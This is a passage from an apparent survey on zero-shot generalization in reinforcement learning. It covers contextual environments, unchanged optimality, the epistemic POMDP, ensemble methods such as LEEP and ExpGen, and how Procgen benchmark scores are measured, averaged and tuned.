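A different assumption is that the environment changes smoothly with the context, so that a small change in friction, for example, has only a small effect. In *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017) study this assumption for contexts the agent can see, such as a patient's test results before treatment. Their algorithm groups similar contexts and pools the data within each group. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of factors in the context. If one factor needs ten groups, six factors need a million. Modi and colleagues prove that, with smoothness alone, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

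Smoothness is not necessary for generalization either. *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* (2026) constructs a family of environments in which the dynamics change abruptly with the context, but only in a state the agent cannot reach.

In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar make stronger assumptions so that an agent can train in a single context *c*₀. The agent sees the context, and it also knows the derivatives of the dynamics and the reward, meaning how fast each changes as the context changes. An engineer who has the equations of motion can often calculate these. The method uses a *Q*-function, which gives the return an agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and then follows its policy. The *Q*-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

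*Q*(*s*, *a*, *c*) = the expected value of *R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′, *c*)

where *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action. An agent that has trained only in *c*₀ has no data on *R* and *s*′ in other contexts. The context-enhanced Bellman equation replaces them with straight-line estimates based on the derivatives. With deterministic dynamics, for example, the estimated next state is

*s*′ in context *c* ≈ *s*′ in context *c*₀ + (*c* − *c*₀) × the derivative of *s*′ with respect to *c*

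A one-dimensional version of their simplest test environment shows how the estimates work. The next state is *s* + *a* + *c*, and the reward is the next state multiplied by *c*. In the training context, *c* = 0.1, an agent in state 2 takes action 0.5, reaches state 2.6 and earns 0.26. For *c* = 0.3, the method correctly estimates a next state of 2.8 but estimates a reward of 0.80 instead of 0.84. For *c* = 0.2, which is half as far from the training context, it estimates a reward of 0.53 instead of 0.54, so the error falls from 0.04 to 0.01.

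Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in the *Q*-function is also at most proportional to the square of the distance from *c*₀, if the discount factor is low enough for the dynamics. A policy that is nearly optimal for the estimated *Q*-function is then nearly optimal in the real environments close to *c*₀.

The method adjusts each recorded transition to what it would have been in a nearby context and trains on the result. Experiments compared this with ordinary training in one context and with training in simulations of nearby contexts. On a pendulum task with varying gravity and goals, the adjusted data and the nearby simulations both consistently beat ordinary training. On a task where a simulated cheetah had to run at different target speeds, the adjusted data did about as well as the nearby simulations and better than ordinary training at most speeds. Ordinary training did best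 at target speeds above 2.6.

The adjustment requires deterministic transitions and known derivatives, so it suits quantities such as mass or gravity in a simulator. It doesn't work for level seeds, because consecutive seeds can produce unrelated levels.

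## When one policy can be optimal in every context

Malik and colleagues' positive result relied on a policy that is nearly optimal in every environment of the family. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) proposes a similar condition as a rule for designing benchmarks: a single policy should be optimal in every training and test context. If no such policy exists, even a perfect learner will fall short in some contexts, so a low test score may reflect the benchmark as much as the agent.

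In many benchmarks, one policy can be optimal in every context. Changing the background of a CoinRun level doesn't change when the character should jump. If only a robot's starting position changes, one policy can still be optimal from every position.

### Why supervised learning meets the condition automatically

Mirroring or brightening a photograph of a dog doesn't change its correct label. A classifier's loss on an image depends only on its answer for that image, so one function can give the best answer for every image and have the lowest possible loss on each image as well as on average. The practical problem is finding that function. The best answers would conflict only if the same image had two different correct labels, and Irpan and Song point out that supervised learning assumes this doesn't happen.

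The same observation can require different actions in different contexts. In many simulated robot tasks, the observation lists each joint's position and velocity. If a benchmark varies gravity or friction without including them in the observation, a single observation isn't enough to predict how the joints will accelerate. A robot in a given pose may need to push harder under high gravity than under low gravity, but a policy that depends only on the current observation has to respond the same way in both cases.

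In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) call a state a "conflict state" if the agent can reach it in two contexts and the optimal actions differ. They show that only conflict states can prevent a policy that depends on the state but not the context from being optimal in both contexts. If there are none, we can build a policy that is optimal in both by starting with the optimal policy for one context, which is also optimal in every state the two contexts share. In states that the agent can reach only in the other context, we use that context's optimal action. The starting square of the corridor in the previous section is a conflict state, since a long push is best on a rough floor and a short push on a slippery one. Differences in reward between contexts can also create conflict states.

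### Showing the context or adding memory

The most direct fix is to include the context in the observation, so that the policy can choose the right action for the friction it observes. Benjamins and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the family, a policy that is optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if the policy sees the context. However, the measured benefit of showing the policy physical parameters varies by task.

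Researchers can read friction directly from a simulator but not from a real floor. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy that depends on seeing the context may therefore be of little use to a robot outside the simulator. Irpan and Song themselves call it impractical to give the policy the context. They describe a compromise from 2017 in which researchers trained a policy with the true parameters and trained a separate model to estimate those parameters from recent states and actions. At test time, the policy used the estimates.

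A policy with memory can do this estimation by itself. If it remembers recent observations and actions, it can calculate acceleration from two successive velocities and work out how strong gravity is. In a 2018 experiment that Irpan and Song cite, a recurrent network trained with randomized dynamics encoded the hidden parameters in its internal state. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) treats memory as a remedy that can in principle handle any kind of hidden information, including information about the state or the dynamics. The agent in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) also infers a hidden context from its past interactions.

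Memory can also make overfitting easier. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent policy on 128 mazes with the goal and walls invisible, so the agent could find a wall only by trying to walk through it. The agent succeeded in 85 percent of attempts at the training mazes but did about as well as a random policy in new ones. They argue that an agent with memory can use its movements to identify which training maze it is in, then follow the route it learned for that maze.

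### Settling for the best average

Another option is to leave the context hidden and look for the policy with the highest average return. Roboticists often do this by randomizing the physics of a simulator during training. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) calls the resulting policies robust, meaning that they work for a whole set of environments. But the policy with the highest average return may not be optimal in any of them.

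A ten-step game has two equally likely contexts, X and Y, which the agent can't see. Action A gives a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, and action B does the reverse. Action C gives 0.7 in both.

| Policy | Total in X | Total in Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always play C | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Try A, and switch to B if it pays nothing | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| See the context and play the best action | 10 | 10 | 10 |

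Always playing C is the best that a policy without memory can do, even though C is not the best action in either context. Each time such a policy plays A or B, it earns 0.5 on average, so any mixture that includes them does worse than C alone. Always playing C earns 3 points less than the 10 earned by an agent that sees the context. Benjamins and colleagues call this average shortfall from the best possible return in each context the optimality gap. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* uses a milder version of unchanged optimality as its objective, requiring only that a policy come within some margin of the best return in every test context. Always playing C meets this requirement if the margin is at least 3.

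Memory reduces the gap to 0.5. Trying A first wastes one step in half of the episodes but reveals the context for the remaining nine steps, whereas C gives the same reward in both contexts and so reveals nothing. Trying A is worthwhile in any episode of two or more steps, but C would be better in a one-step episode. Even with memory, no policy is optimal in both contexts, because the best first move depends on the context, which the policy can't yet see.

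Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove upper bounds on this loss. They compare the best memory-based policy for a randomized simulator to the best policy for the real environment, which they assume is one of the simulated ones. With finitely many, clearly distinct simulated environments, the loss over an episode of *H* steps grows no faster than (log *H*)³. If the environments are hard to tell apart, it grows roughly as √*H* at most, which is still a shrinking share of the total reward as episodes get longer.

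These bounds assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited average time. If it can't, one mistake can be permanent, and the loss can grow in proportion to *H*. For example, if the corridor robot tests a slippery floor with a long push, it falls off the end and can't use what it has learned.

Irpan and Song accept that a robust average policy may be good enough in practice, but object that it makes the results of training harder to interpret. A policy that is optimal in every context is also among the best for any training set, but when no such policy exists, the best one depends on which contexts the training set contains. Suppose X appears three times as often as Y in training. Always playing A then averages 7.5, against 7 for C, so a perfect learner without memory would choose A and average only 5 in the test. Irpan and Song consider such a benchmark closer to a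 test of memorization. In *Recent RL Papers I've Worked On*, Irpan advises anyone who changes the dynamics to make the change observable to the policy.

That rule is sensible for a benchmark meant to test whether an agent has learned a general skill. For a benchmark meant to test how an agent copes with a floor it can't measure in advance, a fairer standard is the best return that a policy with memory could achieve, which is 9.5 in the game above.

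### When limited training hides the context

Even if a policy that is optimal everywhere exists, the agent may not be able to learn it. Irpan and Song construct an extreme case in which the agent sees only a cryptographic hash of the state, a scrambled version that is very hard to unscramble. An agent that could unscramble it could act optimally in every level, but learning to do so would take an impractical amount of data. Memorizing what works in each training level is much easier.

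Ghosh and colleagues argue that a similar problem occurs in ordinary tasks whenever training contexts are few. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map correctly in the training zoos, so standard training favours the map. But if it reads only 85 percent of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek in new zoos, even though peeking was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

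The map shows where the otters are, so nothing in this task is hidden in the usual sense, but the robot does not know how to read some of the maps. Uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge is called epistemic, and Ghosh and colleagues describe its effect with what they call the epistemic POMDP.

Suppose the agent begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work. Its training data *D* rule out some possibilities and make others more likely, which gives the posterior, *P*(*M* | *D*). Each *M* is one possible version of the environment and covers every context in the family, including those the agent hasn't seen. For the zookeeper, each *M* is one way of matching maps to enclosures that agrees with all the training zoos.

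An episode of the epistemic POMDP begins with a random draw of *M* from the posterior. The agent then acts in *M* for the whole episode without knowing which version it is in. A policy *π* has the value

*J*(*π*) = the expected return of *π* in *M*, averaged over *P*(*M* | *D*)

If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time, given what the agent saw in training. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best one to deploy.

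This result is compatible with the principle of unchanged optimality. The zoo task satisfies the principle, because a policy that read every map correctly would be optimal in every zoo. But the training zoos are consistent with several ways of reading a new map, which can send the robot to different enclosures, so no single policy is optimal in all the environments the robot still has to consider possible. If there are only a few training zoos, the robot with the best test score may be one that peeks, even though peeking isn't optimal in any zoo. With enough training zoos, the robot would read maps reliably, and following the map would be better than peeking.

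A policy that is optimal in nearly all environments can still perform badly on average. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with an action that usually gives a reward of 1 but gives a large negative reward in rare environments. If 1 percent of environments are bad and the reward there is -200, always taking the action loses about 1 point per step on average. Choosing at random between this action and one that always gives 0 loses half as much.

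### Guessing a label more than once

Ghosh and colleagues also turned image classification into a reinforcement learning task. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses which of ten labels is correct. After a wrong guess, it loses 1 point and guesses again for the same picture. The episode ends when it guesses correctly or after 20 steps.

A DQN agent trained on 10,000 pictures learned a policy that has no memory and always makes the same guess for the same picture. On a new picture, it either succeeds at once or repeats the same wrong answer until the episode ends. Two variants that behave identically on the training pictures did better on new ones. One guesses at random if its first answer is wrong. The other works by elimination, trying the labels in order from most to least likely.

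Elimination is the best possible strategy in the epistemic POMDP for this task, but it requires memory. A policy without memory has to guess with the same probabilities at every step. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that label *y* is correct, given the training data, and let *q*(*y*) be the probability that the policy guesses *y*. If *y* is correct, the policy makes 1/*q*(*y*) − 1 wrong guesses on average before it succeeds. Without a time limit or discounting, the expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

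*W* = Σ *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*) − 1

where the sum is over all labels. To find the best *q*, consider moving a tiny amount of guessing probability *δ* from label *y* to label *z*. This adds about *δp*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)² wrong guesses and saves about *δp*(*z*)/*q*(*z*)². At the optimum, no such move can help, so *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)² must be the same for every label. It follows that

*q*(*y*) = √*p*(*y*) / Σ √*p*(*z*)

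The policy should guess each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. Suppose that only two labels are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The square root of 0.8 is twice the square root of 0.2, so the policy should guess the likelier label two-thirds of the time. This gives

*W* = 0.8/(2/3) + 0.2/(1/3) − 1 = 0.8

| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Guess each label half the time | 1.0 |
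| Guess each label as often as it is correct (80 and 20 percent) | 1.0 |
| Use the square-root rule (67 and 33 percent) | 0.8 |
| Eliminate wrong answers, which requires memory | 0.2 |

Matching the probabilities is no better than ignoring them, because the policy rarely tries the less likely label and so takes a long time to find it when it is correct. Always guessing the more likely label is worse. It fails in 20 percent of episodes, which would never end without a step limit. With a limit of 20 steps, it makes 4 wrong guesses per episode on average.

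*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) had already derived the square-root rule for an agent that keeps attempting a task until it succeeds. In one example, a cookie is in one of two jars, and someone who always looks in the same jar may never find it. In another, a physician doesn't know which illness a patient has and wants to cure it in as few visits as possible. The paper uses the rule to explain why maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for acting unpredictably, often works well.

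A general bonus for randomness isn't enough, however, because the agent should be random only where it is uncertain. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, the goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right of a branching path, and a failed attempt sends the agent back to the start. The best policy without memory chooses a side at random at the first fork and then keeps to that side, so each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success. If there are ten forks and the agent also takes a wrong turn 10 percent of the time at each of the other nine, its chance falls to about 19 percent.

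### LEEP and later ensemble methods

The true posterior is impractical to compute for a game with image observations. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with LEEP ("linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP"). An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks. If the networks disagree about what to do in a new level, the training levels probably didn't contain enough information to determine the right action.

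LEEP draws four random samples from the training levels, with repeats allowed, so each sample leaves out some levels and overlaps with the others. It trains one policy on each sample using PPO. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives it, then rescales these values to add up to 1. If one policy strongly favours going left and another going right, the combined policy gives both a substantial chance. During training, each policy is also penalised for differing from the combined policy, which discourages behaviour that suits only its own sample of levels.

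Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, four Procgen games in which earlier work had found large generalization gaps. They used 200 training levels and five runs per game. LEEP had clearly higher test returns than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish it matched PPO and varied less between runs. Its generalization gap was smaller than PPO's in all four games. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, and LEEP avoided this decline.

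Experiments on Maze and Heist compared LEEP with altered versions to find out which parts mattered. In Maze, four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Averaging the policies' probabilities instead of taking the highest also lowered the test return. Distral, an older multi-task method with a similar structure, sped up training but didn't bring the same gain on new levels. LEEP's benefit therefore doesn't come only from having several networks.

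Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four samples give a crude approximation of the posterior and that better approximations may be hard to scale. Limited GPU memory kept them from using more policies without slowing training considerably. LEEP's policies also have no memory of the episode, so they can hedge by acting randomly but can't rule out options that have already failed.

Zisselman and colleagues later tested LEEP on all 16 Procgen games, again with 200 training levels. Its average test score was higher than PPO's in Maze, Heist and BigFish and lower in the other 13, although some of the differences were small. They compared it with their own method, ExpGen, which trains ten policies to earn reward and one recurrent policy to explore. When enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it explores for a few steps in the hope of reaching a place where they agree.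 These are test scores from six of the games:

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |

LEEP did badly in StarPilot and Miner even on the training levels, so its low test scores there are not mainly a failure to generalize. In StarPilot, for example, it scored 5.3 in training, while PPO scored 29.0. LEEP divides its training steps among four policies, which may have left each one undertrained.

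ExpGen works partly because exploration carries over well to new levels. In Maze, the exploring policy's generalization gap was 1.7 percent, compared with 38.8 percent for a policy trained to reach the goal. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that an agent can memorize a route to a particular goal more easily than the varied behaviour needed to visit a whole maze. In several other games, such as Plunder and Climber, methods that encourage the agent to ignore irrelevant features did better than the PPO version of ExpGen. Zisselman and colleagues also warn that exploring during a test is risky where one wrong action could be disastrous.

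An ensemble can also help after training has finished. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) train several new networks to copy a finished policy, a process called distillation. Under certain assumptions, they prove a bound on the copies' performance in new environments, which supports using an ensemble and as much data from the training environments as possible. In their experiments, an ensemble trained on varied data generalized significantly better than the policy it copied.

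## Choosing training and test contexts and reading the score

An environment becomes a benchmark only when researchers add an evaluation protocol, which fixes the training contexts, the test contexts and the amount of experience the agent may collect. For example, LEEP and ExpGen trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game. Training on 100,000 levels of the same games would have made the test much easier. Kirk and colleagues warn that even subtle differences between protocols can favour one method over another.

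A protocol can limit the number of training contexts. Kirk and colleagues call this context efficiency, by analogy with sample efficiency, which concerns the number of time steps. On Procgen's easy setting, the 25 million training steps average 125,000 per level with 200 training levels and 250 per level with 100,000. The total amount of experience is the same, but the larger set has far more variety.

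### Three protocols for seeded levels

Since neighbouring seeds can give unrelated levels, the main choice for a researcher with a purely seed-based generator is how many levels to train on. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three protocols:

| Training levels | Test levels | What a high test score shows |
|---|---|---|
| One | All levels | The agent learned a general skill from a single example |
| A small set | All levels | The agent learned something general from limited variety |
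| All but a few | The levels held out | The agent did not just memorize its training levels |

Kirk and colleagues found no seed-only benchmark that trains on one level, probably because the task would be too hard. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, an agent trained on one level would soon meet creatures and objects it had never seen.

Procgen uses a set of training levels small enough for an agent to overfit. How many levels that is depends on the generator, as the maze experiments showed. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that the generalization gap in two Procgen games narrowed with more training levels, but that the agents needed more steps to learn.

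Evaluating an agent trained on nearly all levels is a weak test of generalization, because the agent has seen almost everything the generator can produce. Kirk and colleagues still want this kind of evaluation to become the default throughout reinforcement learning, because it is closer to real use than scoring an agent on its training levels.

### Inside and outside the trained range

In a controllable environment, the researcher can also choose which values of each factor to train on. Kirk and colleagues give an example with friction and gravity. In some training contexts, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1. In the rest, gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The researcher can then test the agent in several ways:

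| Friction | Gravity | Type of test | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation | Within the trained contexts |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation | Both values are familiar, but not together |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation | Friction is lower than in training |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation | Both values are higher than in training |

The survey also gives a stricter definition of combinatorial interpolation, which requires the test context to lie in the convex hull of the training contexts, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Here the hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, which excludes the survey's example where both are 0.5. The looser definition, new combinations of familiar values, fits that example better.

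Training is less informative when the factors are linked in this way, because the agent never sees both change at once. Suppose a robot must learn how far it slides before stopping. The true distance is proportional to

1 / (friction × gravity)

Halving either factor doubles the distance, and halving both quadruples it. But the agent could instead learn the rule

1 / friction + 1 / gravity − 1

This rule gives the correct distance in every training context, where one of the factors is always 1. With both factors at 0.5, it gives three times the normal distance instead of four, and the robot brakes too late. More training in the same contexts would not reveal the mistake. If friction and gravity had varied independently between 0.5 and 1, the test would have been ordinary interpolation. Even varying gravity slightly whenever friction varied would have given the agent some evidence against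 the wrong rule.

Some factors, such as friction or the number of obstacles, have a natural order. Others, such as the choice of background picture, do not, so no value lies "between" two others. Kirk and colleagues suggest this order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest:

1. interpolation along an ordered factor
2. new combinations that involve an unordered factor, such as a familiar background with an unfamiliar layout
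3. extrapolation along an ordered factor
4. extrapolation along an unordered factor, such as a background of a new kind

A test also becomes harder as more factors take new values or combinations, and easier with more training contexts or a wider trained range. Training for more time steps in the same contexts helps only up to a point. These rules only partially order tests by difficulty. For example, they don't determine whether a test with one very low friction value is harder than a test with two mildly unusual factors. For the hardest tests, Kirk and colleagues expect standard methods to fail unless the designer adds prior knowledge or the agent can adapt during the episode.

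Benchmarks that train in a single context and test in many mostly vary what the agent observes. The underlying task stays the same, so the policy only has to handle changes in how it looks.

### The generalization gap

The formula for the gap is

Gap(*π*) = *R*(*π*, training contexts) − *R*(*π*, test contexts)

where *R* is the expected return of policy *π*, averaged over the contexts. Three invented agents, in a game scored from 0 to 10, show why the gap can't rank policies by itself:

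| Agent | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Random policy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Ranking by gap would put the random policy first and agent A last, even though A is the best choice for new levels of this game. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend comparing test returns first and using the gap second, for instance to separate agents with similar test returns.

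They do describe a case for agent B. Benchmark games rarely resemble the eventual application, so someone moving to a new task may prefer a method whose training performance reliably predicts its later performance. This assumes that a small gap in the game will remain small in the application, which the benchmark doesn't test.

The gap is more useful for diagnosis. Agent A has learned its training levels well and would gain most from better generalization. Agent B gets barely half the maximum score even in training, and closing its gap completely would add only 0.5. Mediratta, You and colleagues write in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that existing algorithms typically underfit in Procgen and similar environments, and that better training performance often brings better test performance.

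The gap can also be misleading if the two sets of contexts differ in difficulty. If the test levels are easy enough to add 2 points to any agent's return, an agent that has overfitted by 2 points will show no gap.

Even when the gap between training and test scores is large, the test score may be no better than chance. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) recommends measuring a random policy on the same training and test levels. In the ProcGen game Heist, PPO agents trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on new ones, while random play averaged 3.15 on the same new levels. The agents had improved on their training levels with no measurable benefit on new ones, so comparing the gaps of two such agents would reveal little about generalization.

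The score also depends on whether the evaluator samples from the policy's action probabilities or always takes the most probable action. In Miner, Keshari's agents averaged 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play averaged 1.17. Always taking the most probable action may trap an uncertain agent in a repeated mistake that sampling would eventually break, though Keshari did not isolate the cause. These agents had trained for only 8 million steps, and the two methods usually pick the same action when a policy strongly favours one.

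Keshari also checked the code of 12 earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled actions for PPO-type agents, nine of them without explicitly choosing to in the evaluation code. Six reported a running average collected during training, which mixes several versions of the policy. A clearer report would give the score of one fixed version, state how it chose actions, and use the same rule on training and held-out levels.

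### Averaging over games and training runs

Raw scores from different games are on different scales, so researchers normalize them before averaging. Cobbe and colleagues use

normalized return = (*R* − *R*ₘᵢₙ) / (*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*ₘᵢₙ)

where *R*ₘᵢₙ and *R*ₘₐₓ are constants that roughly bound the possible return in each game. Most scores then fall between 0 and 1. Zero doesn't mean random play, however. The minimum comes from a policy trained without seeing the screen, and Keshari measured a random policy at −0.34 in CoinRun.

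Another common method divides each score by PPO's score in the same game. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that a few games then dominate the average. Suppose PPO scores 0.5 and 8 in two games with a range of 0 to 10, and a new method scores 2 and 6. Dividing by PPO's scores gives the new method 4 and 0.75, an average of about 2.4, so it looks more than twice as good as PPO. With the formula above, PPO is slightly ahead, averaging 0.425 to the new method's 0.40.

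Agarwal and colleagues recommend the formula above together with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Ten training runs in each of 16 games give 160 scores, and the interquartile mean averages the middle 80, so one game with extreme scores can't dominate it. It also uses more of the data than the median, which can stay the same even if an agent scores zero on nearly half the games.

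Any such average still depends on which games are included. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, shows that the ranking of two standard algorithms can reverse when the set of Atari games changes, and argues for analysing games individually. LEEP's mixed results across the Procgen games support this advice, since an average would hide that variation.

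Training is random as well, since the network's starting weights and the agent's early choices differ from run to run. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games, then drew small groups of those runs. Researchers commonly use 3 to 10 runs, but a dependable comparison of medians would have needed about 50 to 100.

Few laboratories can do that many runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. With ten runs per game, a program draws ten scores at random from each game's ten, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average over all games. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, though it notes that other methods can give narrower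 ranges when their assumptions hold.

Agarwal and colleagues applied the same caution to published Procgen results. For each claimed improvement, they estimated the chance that a run of the method reported as better would beat a run of the other on a randomly chosen game. Several of these chances were only 50 to 70 percent, and 50 percent means no advantage. This measure ignores the size of an improvement, so a small but consistent gain can score higher than a large gain in a few games.

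The choice of test levels adds further uncertainty. Keshari compared two network designs on Heist using three random draws of test levels. The *p*-value here is the chance of a difference in test return at least as large as the one observed if the designs were equally good. It ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across the draws, so whether the difference was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 depended on which levels were drawn.

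### Keeping test levels out of tuning

Hyperparameters are settings the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. If the researcher tries many settings and keeps the one with the best test score, the test levels have influenced the agent even though it never trained on them.

Part of the error from choosing settings by their test scores is luck. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, with a true test return of 5, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.5. The best of the 20 measurements will average about 5.9, but the chosen setting will average 5 on fresh levels. The chosen setting may also suit the test contexts better than new ones. A researcher who tries several kinds of image distortion in training and keeps the one that scores best on the test backgrounds has used knowledge of those backgrounds.

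*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced a method for choosing which training levels an agent should repeat, and it reports using test levels to tune that method. For each version of the method, the search covered 15 combinations of two settings, with four runs in each of the 16 Procgen games, and compared them by average test return. Procgen can generate an almost unlimited number of new test levels, so luck with particular levels matters less. But the search still used levels beyond the 200 that the protocol allows for learning.

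Choosing when to stop training can leak information in the same way. Some Atari researchers reported the highest evaluation score reached during training instead of the final one. Agarwal and colleagues found that such a difference in scoring had reversed the apparent ranking of two algorithms.

Researchers can prevent the leak with a third set of contexts, the validation set. Mediratta and colleagues use 200 Procgen levels for training, 50 for choosing hyperparameters and which version of the policy to keep, and another 100 for the final score. The 50 validation levels provide extra information about the game, so every method should get the same number of them for the comparison to be fair.

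Choosing settings for an extrapolation test takes more care, because validation contexts from the training range don't show how a setting performs outside it. For a test at friction 0.2, for example, a researcher could train at friction between 0.7 and 1 and choose the settings that score best between 0.5 and 0.7.

Hyperparameter settings can also overfit to the random seeds of the training runs. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tuned agents on some seeds and then retrained them on others. On the pendulum task Acrobot, the best settings did more than four times worse on the new seeds. They recommend using separate seeds for tuning and testing, and giving every method the same tuning budget.

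Unequal tuning budgets can be a serious problem. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of agents that learn from recorded data, found that tuning could substantially improve published baselines and change their ranking. It recommends that researchers report which settings they searched, how many trials they ran and how they chose the final settings.

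According to Castro, it has become less common to follow Machado and colleagues' stricter rule of tuning on some games and reporting scores on others. The rule also requires enough games for tuning. In simulations with six environments, *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that conclusions varied much more when researchers tuned on two of them than on three.

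### What a seed cannot control

A new Procgen seed can change the layout, the artwork and the positions of enemies all at once, so even with a careful split and a sound average, the score can't show which change caused an agent to fail. Kirk and colleagues object that such a benchmark can't measure generalization to a specific factor unless someone labels the generated levels or breaks the generator into its parts. It is also hard to confirm that a test level contains a new combination of factors, so these benchmarks have no equivalent of the friction and gravity tests above.

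Cobbe and colleagues designed Procgen to have this variety, arguing that an agent can master a game only with a policy that is robust to everything the generator varies. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a report on a Procgen competition, likewise calls the games a robust test of learning in diverse settings. A mixture of changes also makes it harder to do well with a method built for one known change, such as a filter that removes backgrounds.

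This is a good defence of Procgen as a test of broad competence, but an average over all levels can hide a specific weakness. If 5 percent of levels had icy floors and an agent failed all of them, its success rate would fall by at most 5 percentage points. The average also doesn't show how the agent would perform on levels unlike any the generator makes.

Kirk and colleagues propose combining the two approaches, using a generator for variety and controlling the factors under study directly. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D climbing game, a program generates the floor layouts and the researcher can control how they look. MiniHack, which is based on NetHack, lets researchers describe a level in as much detail as they want and have the generator fill in the rest. A researcher could test an agent on hundreds of new layouts, change only the floor or the background, and test it on the same layouts again.

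## Benchmarks built from procedurally generated levels

The *Sonic* benchmark has too few levels to show how many training levels an agent needs to play new ones well. With a level generator, researchers can train one agent on a hundred levels and another on a hundred thousand. One team did this first with CoinRun, a game it designed, and then with Procgen. *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (Jesson and Jiang, 2024) calls Procgen the canonical benchmark for generalization in reinforcement learning.

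### CoinRun with more levels and a larger network

The CoinRun generator first picks one of three difficulties at random. The difficulty affects how many sections a level has, how large they are and how often obstacles appear. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply. They did this with two networks. The smaller one, Nature-CNN, has three convolutional layers and comes from early work on Atari games. The larger one, IMPALA-CNN, has 15 layers. These are the percentages of levels that the agents solved:

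| Training levels | Smaller network: training levels | Smaller network: new levels | Larger network: training levels | Larger network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 93 | 76 | 98 | 91 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

When trained on only 100 levels, the larger and smaller networks did equally well on new levels. But the larger network trained on 2,000 levels did better on new levels than the smaller one trained on 16,000.

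Cobbe and colleagues then used a fixed set of 500 levels to compare ways of reducing overfitting. Penalizing large weights, switching off random parts of the network during training (dropout), rescaling the values in each layer (batch normalization) and covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles all helped. Combining several of these was only slightly better than using one, so they may address similar causes. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped more than any of them, whereas training with sticky actions had helped only slightly in the grid mazes described earlier.

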